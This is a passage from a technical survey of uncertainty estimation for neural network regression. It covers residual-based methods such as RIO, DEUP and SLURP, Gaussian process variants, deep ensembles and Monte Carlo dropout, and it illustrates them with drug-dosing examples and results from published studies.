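Suppose a network's errors have a standard deviation of 2 mg/L on its training cases and 5 mg/L on new patients. A 95% interval based on the training residuals is ±3.92 mg/L. For new patients, ±3.92 mg/L is only 0.78 standard deviations, so the interval covers about 57% of outcomes. A 95% interval for them would be ±9.8 mg/L.

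### Why training residuals are too small

In linear regression, for example, the gap arises because the coefficients adjust to the training outcomes, including their noise. If the linear model is correct and has p coefficients, n training cases and noise variance σ², the expected squared residual averages σ²(1 − p/n) on the training cases and σ²(1 + p/n) on new outcomes at the same inputs. With 72 coefficients, 100 cases and a noise standard deviation of 3.8 mg/L, the typical error is 2.0 mg/L on the training cases and 5.0 mg/L on new ones, as in the example above.

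There is no equally simple formula for a neural network, because the number of weights does not determine how closely the network fits the noise. Stopping training early narrows the gap between training and test errors but doesn't close it. Kawashima, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *The Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation Using a Separate Formulation with Virtual Residuals*, trained a network to estimate people's ages from photographs and stopped before its error on validation data began to rise. Most of its training errors were still below one year, while its RMSE on test photographs was 7.4 years.

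RIO learns from training residuals, so it has this problem too. Qiu and colleagues concede it cannot help a network with zero training loss, and they report consistent gains only for networks trained with "proper overfitting prevention". Their equations work for any set of residuals, so a user can fit the GP to residuals from cases the network was not trained on.

### Held-out data and cross-fitting

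The simplest remedy is to fit the residual model to held-out data, which leaves fewer cases for training the network. If the errors are Gaussian, the standard deviation estimated from m held-out residuals has a relative standard error of roughly 1/√(2m), or about 5% for 200 residuals. That is enough to set one interval width for all patients, but learning how the errors differ between kinds of patient takes many more cases.

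Validation data used to decide when to stop training are a compromise. The weights were not fitted to these cases directly, but training was stopped at a point where the error on them was low, so their residuals are slightly too small. A hospital that receives a finished network can use its own patients as held-out data, provided that none of them were in the training set.

Cross-fitting keeps all the data for training but takes more computing time. Kawashima and colleagues split the training data into parts. For each part, they train a separate network on the other parts and use it to predict the part left out. Every training case then has a residual, which they call a virtual residual, from a network that did not train on it. They save these residuals and train the final network on all the data.

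The experiments split the training data into 10 parts for a simulation, 20 for the age task and 30 for estimating distances in indoor photographs. The last task therefore required training 31 networks, one for each part and a final one, though only the final network is needed to make predictions. Using fewer parts takes less computation but leaves less data for training each extra network. With two parts, each extra network trains on half the cases, so its residuals will probably be larger than the final network's errors.

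Cross-fitting also requires the original training data and procedure. Someone who has only the finished network has to use held-out data instead. Qiu and colleagues designed RIO for this situation.

### Learning the size of the error

Using held-out residuals corrects the overall size of the intervals, but a residual GP still cannot learn that errors are more scattered for some patients than for others. A second model, called an error predictor, can learn this by predicting the absolute residual |r| or the squared residual r² instead of r.

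If two similar patients have residuals of +5 and −5, the residuals average zero, while their squares average 25. In the earlier ward example, the squared residuals average 4 for stable patients and 36 for unstable ones. With enough cases, an error predictor can learn both averages and give each group its own interval width.

Squaring removes the sign, so residuals of +5 and +5 have the same mean square, 25, as residuals of +5 and −5. An error predictor trained on squared residuals therefore cannot detect that the network consistently predicts too low, which a GP could have corrected. One can combine the two by first correcting the predictions with a GP and then learning the size of the remaining errors on cases not used to fit the GP.

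The meaning of the model's output depends on its training target. A model trained on r² with squared loss estimates the variance of the error, provided that the errors average zero. One trained on |r| estimates the average absolute error, which for Gaussian errors is 0.80 standard deviations. Absolute residuals are less noisy targets because squaring exaggerates the largest errors. Taking logarithms reduces the influence of these errors further, but transforming the average logarithm back gives too low an estimate. For Gaussian errors, using log r² gives a standard deviation only 53% of the right size. This doesn't affect a ranking, but intervals need rescaling.

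### Networks that output a mean and a variance

A network can also learn the size of its errors during its own training, by outputting a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each case and minimising the Gaussian NLPD.

This approach needs no second model, but it has two known difficulties. For a single case, the score is lowest when s equals |y − μ|, the size of the training residual. As the network overfits, these residuals shrink, and s shrinks with them.

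The two outputs also interfere with each other. Each case pulls on the mean in proportion to (y − μ)/s², so a residual of 6 has a pull of 1.5 if s is 2, but only 0.17 if s is 6. The network can therefore lower its score in a difficult region by raising s, after which it learns little more about the mean there. This helps when the cases really are noisy, because they distort the mean less. A common compromise is to multiply each case's score by s, treated as a constant, which makes the pull proportional to 1/s.

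Kawashima and colleagues avoid both difficulties. Their final network has one output for the prediction, trained on the ordinary residuals, and another for the size of the error, trained on the virtual ones. They compared it with a network trained jointly on a similar score, based on the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. For a test photograph of a 68-year-old, the joint network estimated an age of 59.4 and predicted an error of 2.5 years, when the true error was 8.6. The new method estimated 58.0 and predicted an error of 6.6 years, when the true error was 10.0.

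Over all test photographs in the age task, the root mean squared gap between predicted and actual error fell from 6.10 to 4.99 years. For distances, it fell from 0.482 to 0.399. Without the virtual residuals, the predicted errors in the age task were even smaller than the joint network's, so separating the two outputs was not enough.

However, if the age errors followed a single Laplace distribution, predicting their average size for every face would give a gap of about 5.1 years. Most of the improvement may therefore come from getting the overall size right. The researchers' plot does show larger predicted errors where the actual errors were larger, but the network never predicted an error above 30 years.

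### DEUP and the expected loss

Kawashima and colleagues call their estimates aleatoric, although a virtual residual contains the network's mistakes as well as noise. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) try to separate the two in *DEUP: Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction*. They train an error predictor on held-out cases to estimate the expected loss at each input, then subtract an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty from that loss.

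Suppose outcomes at input x are Gaussian with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the network predicts f(x). The error is the sum of two parts, Y − μ(x), which is noise, and μ(x) − f(x), which is the network's mistake. Squaring the sum and taking the average gives

E[(Y − f(x))²] = σ²(x) + 2(μ(x) − f(x)) E[Y − μ(x)] + (μ(x) − f(x))².

The middle term is zero because the noise averages zero, which leaves

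expected squared error = σ²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))².

Suppose patients with a certain record have a true average trough of 14 mg/L with a standard deviation of 3, and the network predicts 12. The expected squared error is 9 + 4 = 13. Subtracting the aleatoric part, 9, leaves 4 as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

The derivation relies on the cases being held out. On a training case, the network has usually moved its prediction towards the noisy outcome, so the noise and the network's mistake are no longer independent. The middle term is then negative, and the squared residual is too small.

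Lahlou and colleagues argue that this measure captures mistakes that other methods miss. An ensemble, for instance, estimates epistemic uncertainty from how much separately trained networks disagree. If all of them predict 12 when the true average is 14, they agree, so the estimate is zero. An error predictor can learn that such cases have larger errors than noise alone would produce.

The subtraction requires a separate estimate of σ²(x). If researchers have measured the outcome twice at the same input, half the squared difference between the two measurements averages σ²(x), so another model can learn σ²(x) from such pairs. When there are no repeated measurements, Lahlou and colleagues set the aleatoric part to zero and treat the whole expected loss as an upper bound on epistemic uncertainty.

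Small errors in either estimate can cause a large error in the difference. If the estimate of 13 is 20% too low and the estimate of 9 is 20% too high, the difference is 10.4 − 10.8 = −0.4, but uncertainty can't be negative. Lahlou and colleagues got negative values in their own demonstration with noisy data, and recommend clipping them.

### What the DEUP experiments found

DEUP's main purpose is to choose which cases to label next. Each newly labelled case is held out until the network is retrained on it, so DEUP gets held-out data without setting extra data aside. A hospital could also collect held-out data by recording each prediction before the laboratory result arrives.

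After retraining, the errors recorded earlier come from an older version of the network. Lahlou and colleagues therefore supply the error predictor with features that describe the network's training data when each error was recorded, such as the density of the data around the case and another model's uncertainty about the case.

They tested this by searching for the highest point of a 10-dimensional function with many false peaks. A search guided by a GP's own variance got stuck. When an error predictor converted that variance into an expected error, the search consistently reached the true maximum, though there were only three runs. The function had no noise to subtract.

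A test on real measurements was less encouraging. The task was to predict how well pairs of cancer drugs work together, using 1,385 pairs tested on one type of cancer cell. DEUP trained its predictor on only half of the training data, because it needed the other half to measure held-out errors. The table compares DEUP with dropout (which reruns a network with random units switched off), an ensemble of three networks, and DUE (which fits a GP to a network's internal features).

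| Method | Correlation of stated uncertainty with actual error | Coverage of 68% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.14 | 11% |
| Ensemble | 0.30 | 11% |
| DUE | 0.12 | 15% |
| DEUP | 0.47 | 36% |

DEUP was the best at telling large errors from small ones. Its intervals were about four times as wide as the others, but still far too narrow. If the errors were Gaussian, coverage of 36% would mean the stated standard deviations were about half the right size. Learning from held-out errors therefore did not guarantee calibration in this test.

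The dropout and ensemble baselines were also weak. Lahlou and colleagues trained them with plain squared error, so the intervals covered disagreement between predictions but left out the noise in the data. The ensemble also had only three networks, and dropout used only three reruns.

Lahlou and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and measured how well each method ranked the classifier's losses on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. The rank correlation was 0.426 for DEUP, 0.381 for an ensemble of five and 0.287 for dropout. DEUP had an advantage, which a user could copy, because its error predictor had learned from errors on unfamiliar kinds of image. The researchers produced these errors by repeatedly leaving two of the ten classes out of the classifier's training.

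The extra features also mattered to the error predictor. With only the image as input, its correlation was 0.352, worse than the ensemble's. The density and variance features alone gave a correlation of 0.419, and adding the image lowered it to 0.382.

### Error predictors on unfamiliar data

An error predictor is a learned model, and its output doesn't show whether its training data included similar cases. Suppose it fits a straight line to the size of the errors, and the line predicts a standard deviation of 6 mg/L at a creatinine clearance of 40 mL/min and 2 mg/L at 100. At 130, where there were no patients, the line predicts a standard deviation of zero. A residual GP would at least return to its widest interval if both the input and the prediction were unlike those in its training data.

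Yu, Franchi and Aldea (2021), in *SLURP*, tested error predictors on new kinds of data. SLURP is a second network that takes an image and the main network's prediction for it, and learns to predict the absolute error at every pixel without changing the main network. In one task, the main network estimated distances from a single photograph taken from a car. The researchers trained the networks on the KITTI collection, then tested them on KITTI and on Cityscapes, a different collection of street scenes.

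The table gives the AUROC for telling accurate distances from inaccurate ones by their stated uncertainty, where random guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | KITTI | Cityscapes | Cityscapes, after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.686 | 0.420 | 0.705 |
| Mean and variance | 0.882 | 0.386 | 0.741 |
| Ensemble | 0.897 | 0.501 | 0.856 |
| SLURP | 0.895 | 0.400 | 0.849 |

On KITTI, SLURP ranked the pixels almost as well as an ensemble of three models and took 88 milliseconds per image instead of 286. On Cityscapes, the share of pixels with an accurate distance fell from 96% to 18%, so warnings were most needed there, but SLURP's ranking was worse than random. The ensemble did no better than chance, so the failure was not specific to error predictors. The test was also extreme, because KITTI has distance labels for only the lower half of each image. SLURP recovered after further training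 on labelled Cityscapes images.

The shift was milder in a second task, estimating how objects move between two images, for which the networks trained on artificial scenes of flying chairs. Yu and colleagues scored each method by how much worse it is to discard pixels by stated uncertainty than by actual error, so lower is better. On new chair scenes, the error predictor, SLURP, did slightly better than the ensemble (1.20 against 1.26). On real driving scenes it scored 4.69, clearly worse than the ensemble (3.45) and the mean-and-variance network (3.71).

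The main network's prediction was a more useful input than the image. SLURP's score on the driving scenes worsened to 8.40 without the prediction, but changed only to 4.87 without the image. The prediction may help for the same reason as in RIO's output kernel.

Yu and colleagues trained SLURP's second network on the same images as the main one, so it learned from training errors, which are probably smaller than the errors on new images. Their measures depend only on the order of the stated uncertainties, so they can't show whether those uncertainties are too small. An error predictor for dosing would need to be trained on held-out residuals and have its coverage checked.

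Leaving out whole groups, as Lahlou and colleagues did with image classes, gives an error predictor some examples of unfamiliar cases. A hospital network could do this by leaving out one hospital at a time. This only prepares the predictor for differences like those between the network's hospitals, so a new kind of patient may still receive a narrow interval.

### Whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated

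A clinician choosing a dose needs only the total uncertainty, but someone deciding whether to collect more data needs to know how much of it is epistemic. Researchers disagree about whether a model can learn to separate epistemic uncertainty from the rest using ordinary data.

Suppose a network cannot distinguish between two equally common kinds of patient. Their true average troughs are 10 and 16 mg/L, and both have a noise variance of 9. The network predicts 13 mg/L for everyone with a variance of 18, of which 9 is noise and 9 comes from mixing the two kinds. Its mean and variance are right on average. But one outcome per patient isn't enough to determine how much of the variance is noise, because a single, noisier group with a true average of 13 could produce the same outcomes.

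*Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 proof by Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman that no loss function rewards faithful estimates of a model's epistemic uncertainty. DEUP does not contradict this if its noise estimate comes from repeated measurements. Foglia and colleagues also use repeated measurements, with two independent outcomes for every training input.

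In the example, a first outcome of 17 suggests that the patient belongs to the group with an average of 16, so the best prediction for the second outcome rises from 13 to 15.6. If the network could already tell the groups apart, the first outcome would not change its prediction for the second. Foglia and colleagues prove that, for a calibrated model, the predicted covariance between the two outcomes equals the variance caused by mixing different cases, which is 9 here.

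They train one network to predict the first outcome from the input, and the second outcome from the input and the first outcome together. For a new case there is no first outcome, so they draw possible values from the network's own prediction and feed them back as the extra input. The more the second prediction follows these values, the larger the estimated epistemic uncertainty:

covariance ≈ average of (y × μ(x | y)) − μ(x)².

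Here y is a value drawn from the first prediction, μ(x) is the mean of that prediction, and μ(x | y) is the mean after y has been fed back.

If each input has only one outcome, that outcome has to be used twice in training. The network then learns to repeat the first answer, and the covariance equals the total uncertainty. In a simulation where the noise was largest in the middle of the data, the estimate from one outcome used twice also peaked there. With two outcomes per input, the estimate was large only outside the training range, and raising the noise up to threefold did not affect it.

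The method also gave plausible results on physical measurements. Foglia and colleagues trained a network on wind-tunnel data at four air speeds and tested it at a lower speed. The share of variance explained fell from 0.99 to 0.83, and the epistemic estimate rose about thirteenfold on average, although it varied greatly over the five runs. For drone noise, the estimate rose by 49% on three-blade rotors when the training data included rotors with two, four and five blades. It rose by 139% on two-blade rotors when these lay outside the training range, and the predictions for them were less accurate. The researchers did not compare their method with ensembles or DEUP on these data.

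The proofs assume a calibrated model, so they guarantee nothing about unfamiliar cases. Foglia and colleagues argue that a large covariance is still a warning sign, although a small one is not evidence of safety.

Medical data rarely meet the requirement for two independent outcomes. Two measurements of the same blood sample differ only by laboratory error, and two trough levels from the same patient share traits that are missing from the record. In both cases the outcomes are more alike than those of two patients with identical records. Both DEUP and the two-outcome method would then count some aleatoric uncertainty as epistemic, so a hospital might collect thousands more records of the same kind without improving its predictions.

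## Other Gaussian process methods, ensembles and dropout

RIO and the error predictors add a second model to a network that still makes the predictions. In other GP methods, the GP replaces the whole network or its last layer, or is built into the network. Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, the usual points of comparison, don't use a GP. Deep ensembles estimate uncertainty from how much the predictions of several networks differ, and Monte Carlo dropout does the same with several altered copies of one network.

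### Replacing the network

A plain GP works on the raw inputs, and its variance measures how far a case is from the training cases, with distance defined by the kernel. This can work very well when the kernel suits the problem. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) compares models of the small eddies that a flow simulation cannot compute directly. An exact GP was much more accurate than any of the networks and gave the best uncertainty estimates, followed by a deep ensemble. But exact GPs are impractical for large data sets, and a sparse GP with 1,000 inducing points gave high uncertainty in the same test, probably because so few points could not represent the whole input space.

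A neural network GP keeps the assumptions built into a network's architecture but not the network itself. Imagine a network with random weights whose hidden layers get wider and wider. Its output is a sum of more and more small, independent contributions, so its values at any set of inputs become jointly Gaussian. In the limit, the network is therefore a GP. Its kernel follows from the architecture, one layer at a time:

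k_next(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(u) φ(v)].

Here φ is the activation function, and σ_b² and σ_w² set the variances of the random biases and weights. The numbers u and v are jointly Gaussian, with the previous layer's covariance for the two cases. With ReLU units and no biases, a correlation of 0 between two cases becomes 0.32 after one layer, and a correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.61. More layers raise the correlations further, so in a very deep network of this kind the correlation between any two cases is close to 1.

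Fitting this GP gives the same predictions as exact Bayesian inference on the infinitely wide network. The variance measures how much the random networks that agree with the data differ at a new input. Computation time grows with n³, as for any exact GP. The main weakness is that the architecture fixes the kernel in advance, so the method cannot learn useful features from the data as a finite network does. Also, doubling every input to a ReLU network without biases doubles its output, so the prior spread grows with distance from zero rather than distance from the training cases, and this can inflate the variance.

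### Giving the last layer to a Gaussian process

Deep kernel learning, which Wilson, Hu and colleagues introduced in 2016, replaces the last layer of a network with a GP. The rest of the network turns each input x into features h(x), and the GP compares two cases using the kernel k(h(x), h(x′)). Training adjusts the network and the kernel together. With inducing points, the method needs only one training run and one evaluation per case. Its variance reflects how far a case's features are from those of the training cases, so it is useful only if the network gives unfamiliar inputs features that differ from those of the training cases.

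Training does little to ensure this. In the vancomycin example, suppose that all training patients are adults and that their age makes no difference once their creatinine clearance is known. The network can then ignore age. If it does, a five-year-old with a clearance of 60 mL/min gets the same features as an adult with the same clearance, and an equally narrow interval, although the drug may behave differently in children. This is called feature collapse: the learned representation maps unfamiliar inputs onto familiar ones. Changing the kernel in the last layer cannot fix it, because the GP never receives the patient's age.

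*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) credits the idea of feature collapse to a 2020 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues. In a follow-up, *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021), they proposed a remedy, which is to constrain the network so that it roughly preserves distances:

a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖, with a > 0.

The lower bound stops different inputs from getting the same features, and the upper bound stops tiny changes in the input from causing large jumps in the features. Each block of the network adds a learned change g(x) to its input x. Spectral normalisation, which limits how much a weight matrix can stretch any vector, keeps g from stretching distances by more than a factor c. If c is below 1, each block scales distances by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c.

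This guarantee becomes weak with many blocks. For c = 0.5 and ten blocks, the distance between two cases' features could be anywhere from 0.001 to 58 times the distance between their inputs. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) makes the more basic objection that the networks used in practice for images also shrink the image between blocks, which the usual proof does not allow for, and that a constant above 1 usually works better. The remedy does improve uncertainty estimates, but the proof does not explain why.

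The remedy also preserves differences that don't matter. If the inputs include 50 irrelevant measurements, the features must retain those too, so the child's age may contribute only a small part of the total distance.

SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), which Liu, Lin and colleagues proposed in 2020, combines the same constraint with an approximate GP in the last layer. The approximation uses a fixed number of random features, so the computation needed for each prediction does not grow with the number of training cases. SNGP still requires training the network in a particular way, so someone who has only a finished network cannot use it. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) said that SNGP and other earlier methods based on feature distance or density did not match deep ensembles. Distance-preserving deep kernels remain in use, for example in *Transformed Latent Variable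 Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026), which extends them to problems with several outputs.

### A Gaussian process inside a frozen network

Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026) introduced GAPA (Gaussian Process Activations) in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*. GAPA leaves a trained network's weights and point predictions unchanged. They pass the training inputs through the network once and store the values entering a chosen layer's activation functions. Then they replace each activation function φ with a GP whose prior mean is φ.

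The GP's "observations" are the values of φ at the stored points. Because φ is also the prior mean, every residual is zero and the posterior mean is φ everywhere. The posterior variance is above zero away from the stored points, because the GP models φ as uncertain there. With one stored point and negligible noise, the variance is 22% of its maximum at a distance of half a length scale, 63% at one length scale and almost 100% at three.

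Fixed rules then carry this variance through the rest of the network. A linear layer multiplies each unit's variance by the square of its weight and adds up the results. An activation function multiplies the variance by the square of its slope at the mean input. These rules take only one pass through the network, but they can lose uncertainty. If the input to a later ReLU unit has a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, the slope at the mean is zero, so the rule passes on no variance, even though the unit would be active about 46% of the time.

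GAPA's epistemic variance is computed without observed outcomes, so two networks with the same stored values get the same variance even if one makes errors ten times as large. The variance measures how unfamiliar a case is to the network rather than how wrong the prediction is likely to be, and it misses any unfamiliarity that earlier layers have removed. For regression, Bergna and colleagues add a separately learned noise variance that depends on the input.

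They tested the method on data about flight delays, taxi trips and the release years of songs. The table also gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for the taxi data. Like the NLPD, the CRPS is lowest on average for the true distribution, but it penalises very large errors less.

| Method | NLPD, flights | NLPD, songs | NLPD, taxis | CRPS, taxis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 5.12 | 3.67 | 3.78 | 3.76 |
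| Dropout | 5.10 | 3.69 | 3.85 | 4.59 |
| Ensemble | 5.05 | 3.64 | 3.63 | 3.38 |
| GAPA | 4.95 | 3.47 | 3.11 | 4.04 |

GAPA had the best NLPD on all three datasets, although part of the gain may come from the learned noise variance rather than the GP. On the taxi data, its CRPS was worse than the unmodified network's, which makes the same point predictions. Perhaps GAPA's distributions were wide enough to help with a few very large errors but too wide for ordinary trips.

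The researchers measured how well each method distinguished CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers. One network had an AUROC of 0.885 on its own, 0.901 with SNGP and 0.931 with GAPA. For a deeper network, the scores were 0.924, 0.940 and 0.953. VaLLA, which estimates uncertainty about the network's weights, did about as well as GAPA (0.928 and 0.960) but took roughly 100 times as long on the test images.

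GAPA is fast because it uses only the 50 nearest stored points for each case. Using fewer points can only raise the variance, so this shortcut does not make the GP overconfident. Its main limitation is memory. For a language model with 3,072 values per layer, storing 100,000 points would take about 1.2 gigabytes for one layer at single precision.

### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

A deep ensemble, as Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed it in 2017, is a set of K networks with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. Each member j outputs a mean μⱼ and a variance σⱼ² and trains on the Gaussian NLPD. *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes* (2025) gives the usual formulas for combining them:

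μ = (1/K) Σ μⱼ and σ² = (1/K) Σ (σⱼ² + μⱼ²) − μ².

The second formula equals the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. If five members predict troughs of 11, 12, 12.5, 13 and 14 mg/L, each with a standard deviation of 4 mg/L, the combined mean is 12.5 mg/L. The average variance is 16 and the variance of the means is 1, so the combined variance is 17 and the standard deviation is 4.1 mg/L. The average variance mainly represents scatter in the outcomes, while the variance of the means represents disagreement between the members and serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

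Many studies train the ensemble members on squared error and use only their disagreement to estimate uncertainty. In the example, this would shrink the standard deviation from 4.1 to 1. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification* (2025) uses this method and calls it a practical but heuristic measure. In *Interpolation of GEDI Biomass Estimates with Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a study of forest biomass, ensembles of five networks were much better calibrated when each member also predicted a variance. Even then, the errors were spread 1.76 times as widely as the stated standard deviations implied.

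As Lahlou and colleagues pointed out, the disagreement between members does not reveal an error they all share. If each member's predicted mean has error b + eⱼ, where b is the same for all members and the eⱼ are independent with mean zero and variance v, then the variance of the members' means estimates only v, because b cancels in the differences between them. The combined prediction of K members has expected squared error b² + v/K. With v = 1, b = 3 and five members, this is 9.2, while the expected variance of the members' means is 1. Adding members reduces v/K but not b².

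The members of an ensemble are likely to share errors because they have so much in common. If the training records contain no patients on renal replacement therapy, no member can learn how those patients differ from others, whatever its starting weights. The members may still disagree about such patients, but nothing ensures that the size of their disagreement matches the size of their error.

Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, builds an ensemble from a single network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, and the Monte Carlo version also does this when making predictions. It runs the network several times on the same case, with different units switched off, and combines the outputs with the ensemble formulas. This requires one training run but perhaps 20 to 50 evaluations per case.

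The size of the disagreement depends directly on the dropout rate p. Suppose the last layer adds up hidden values hᵢ with weights wᵢ, and dropout scales up the remaining units to keep the average constant. The variance between runs is then

p / (1 − p) × Σ wᵢ² hᵢ².

Raising the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.5 with the same weights triples the standard deviation. The number of similar training cases does not appear in this formula and can affect the standard deviation only through the weights and hidden values. Because the standard deviation depends on the dropout rate, "Concrete dropout" learns a rate for each layer during training, but this does not tie the rates to the size of the network's errors.

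The standard deviation is also imprecise when there are few ensemble members or dropout runs. Its relative standard error is roughly 1/√(2(S − 1)) for S independent Gaussian samples, which is 35% for five members and 16% for 20 runs.

### Accurate predictions with uninformative uncertainty

The plain GP did less well in a study of magnetic materials. *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks* (Wager, Moustafa and colleagues, 2026) compares a GP, an ensemble of random forests and a dropout network that also predicts a noise variance. The first task was to predict Curie temperatures, above which materials lose their permanent magnetism. The results are averages over ten random splits of the data, with 30% of the cases in each test set. The calibration gap is the difference between stated and observed coverage, averaged over many levels.

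| Method | R² | Average stated standard deviation | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP | 0.81 | 159 K | 0.10 |
| Random forests | 0.80 | 45 K | 0.25 |
| Dropout network, total | 0.69 | 123 K | 0.04 |
| Dropout network, disagreement only | 0.69 | 36 K | 0.26 |

The dropout network was the least accurate but had the best-calibrated total uncertainty. Almost all of that calibration came from the learned noise variance, since the disagreement among its sampled predictions was badly overconfident on its own. The forests were also overconfident, but they were the best at ranking their predictions by likely error. Discarding their most uncertain predictions reduced the average error of the rest faster than it did for the other two models. The GP's intervals were too wide, and its ranking was the weakest.

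The second data set contains about 300 neodymium-based magnets, each measured at five temperatures. The GP was the most accurate model for both magnetic properties, with an R² of 92.6% for magnetisation and 96.9% for the anisotropy field, which reflects how strongly the material holds its direction of magnetisation. But when Wager and colleagues discarded the predictions with the largest estimated uncertainty, the average error of the rest went up. They called the GP's uncertainty estimates "uninformed and meaningless" for this task.

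This judgement is about ranking, so the intervals could still have had reasonable average coverage. The data may also explain the failure. If the random split separated individual measurements rather than whole compositions, about 99% of test cases had a training case with the same composition at another temperature. Most test cases would then be close to the training data, so distance from it would be little help in identifying wrong predictions. The GP also had a single noise variance, so it could not account for some kinds of magnet being harder to predict.

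The comparison also gave the dropout networks an advantage. Wager and colleagues tried several architectures for each property and kept those with a high R² and the steepest fall in error as uncertain predictions were discarded. That fall in error was also the measure they reported. They describe no such selection for the GP. Even so, the disagreement between the dropout network's predictions was unreliable for magnetisation, where discarding more cases eventually raised the error again, though it worked much better for the anisotropy field.

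### A comparison on engineering simulations

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) compares a GP last layer, concrete dropout and an ensemble of five networks. CAE stands for computer-aided engineering, and a surrogate is a network that imitates a slow simulation. In the main test, the networks predicted air pressure and friction over the surface of a car. The training set contained 3,252 cars with sloping "fastback" rears, and the table gives results for 100 other fastbacks. The rank correlation measures how closely the ranking of points on the same car by estimated uncertainty matches their ranking by actual error.

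| Method | Coverage of 95% interval | Coverage after rescaling | NLPD after rescaling | Rank correlation with error | Evaluations per car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP last layer | 90% | 95% | 0.91 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Dropout | 51% | 95% | 1.24 | 0.56 | 20 |
| Ensemble | 68% | 95% | 1.32 | 0.55 | 5 |

The GP looks best mainly because a small network, which learns the size of the remaining errors, adds a second variance to the GP's own. The GP's own standard deviation was only about 10% of the total, so it contributed about 1% of the variance, and leaving it out would have narrowed the intervals by roughly half a percent. The dropout network and the ensemble had no such added variance and reported only the disagreement among their own predictions, which explains much of their poor coverage.

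The ranking is therefore a fairer comparison. The GP's own variance had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the error, still somewhat higher than for dropout or the ensemble.

Rescaling the standard deviations using the errors on another 100 fastbacks corrected the coverage of all three methods. The scaling factors were 1.2 to 1.4 for the GP, 2.6 to 3.4 for the ensemble and 3.6 to 5.0 for dropout. The corrected intervals worked unevenly on other body styles, and the ensemble's worked best.

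Engineers usually want the total drag, which adds up the forces over the whole surface. If the errors at 10,000 points each have a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of 100 if they are independent and 10,000 if they are identical. The ensemble can account for shared errors because each member predicts the whole surface and so gives its own value for the drag. The stated uncertainty in drag was then 15 to 22 times as large as when the points were treated as independent. For dropout, it was only about 1.1 times as large. The GP gave a separate variance for each point and no information on how the errors vary together. No method's stated uncertainty in drag tracked the actual errors consistently enough to show which method was best.

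In a second test, on simulated car crashes, the GP model had better coverage but much worse predictions. At selected points in the passenger compartment, its RMSE was 59.5 mm, compared with 30.5 mm for dropout and 31.6 mm for the plain network. Before rescaling, its 95% intervals covered 83% of outcomes, while dropout's covered only 46%. After rescaling, dropout had the better NLPD. The GP's errors were 3.5 times as large on two of the seven test crashes as on the others, but its intervals for those two were no wider.

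### A residual Gaussian process beside an ensemble

The RIO tests on regression left out ensembles, but a newer residual GP has been compared with an ensemble. *Geometry-Aware Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Operator Learning* (Vendrell-Gallart, Negarandeh and Bostanabad, 2026) fits a GP to the residuals of a frozen neural operator, a network that predicts a whole physical field, such as the pressure around a wing, for different shapes. The method, REEF-GP (Residual on Embedded Features Gaussian Process), builds on Kennedy and O'Hagan's model of simulator error.

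REEF-GP differs from RIO in two main ways. First, its kernel compares locations and features from three of the network's layers, and multiplies these parts instead of adding them. Second, a small extra network predicts a noise variance for each point, whereas RIO uses a single noise variance for all points. Spectral normalisation limits feature collapse in the part that prepares the features for the kernel, but it cannot restore information that the frozen network has already lost.

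The researchers tested the method on five problems and compared it with an ensemble of five networks, dropout with 50 runs and four other methods. For the two problems below, they trained on 500 shapes and tested on 250.

| Method | Wing error | Wing NLPD | Wing CRPS (×10⁻⁴) | Car error | Car NLPD | Car CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 1.24% | – | – | 8.62% | – | – |
| REEF-GP | 1.24% | −3.51 | 39.8 | 8.52% | 2.84 | 2.05 |
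| Ensemble | 1.06% | −3.46 | 28.6 | 7.73% | 4.16 | 1.88 |
| Dropout | 1.58% | −3.38 | 44.9 | 9.04% | 17.21 | 2.52 |

The ensemble was more accurate and had the better CRPS on both problems. REEF-GP had the better NLPD, clearly so on the cars, and added uncertainty estimates in about a tenth of the extra training time the ensemble needed. This makes it a good option for someone who doesn't have time to train five networks.

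Its lead on the NLPD is weaker evidence of better uncertainty estimates, because the ensemble's variance again came only from disagreement among its members. In the engineering study by Tangsali and colleagues, rescaling alone lowered an ensemble's NLPD from 4.41 to 1.32. Vendrell-Gallart and colleagues did not report a rescaled ensemble with these results, so a user who rescales the ensemble on held-out data might find that the methods rank differently.

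The GP also seems to have learned little from individual residuals. Its correction left the error on the wings unchanged and reduced the error on the cars by only about 1%, far less than RIO's best reductions. Increasing the number of training points available to each GP from 500 to 25,000 changed the NLPD on the wings only from −3.50 to −3.51. The choice of features mattered more, as the NLPD was −2.75 with features from the first layer alone.

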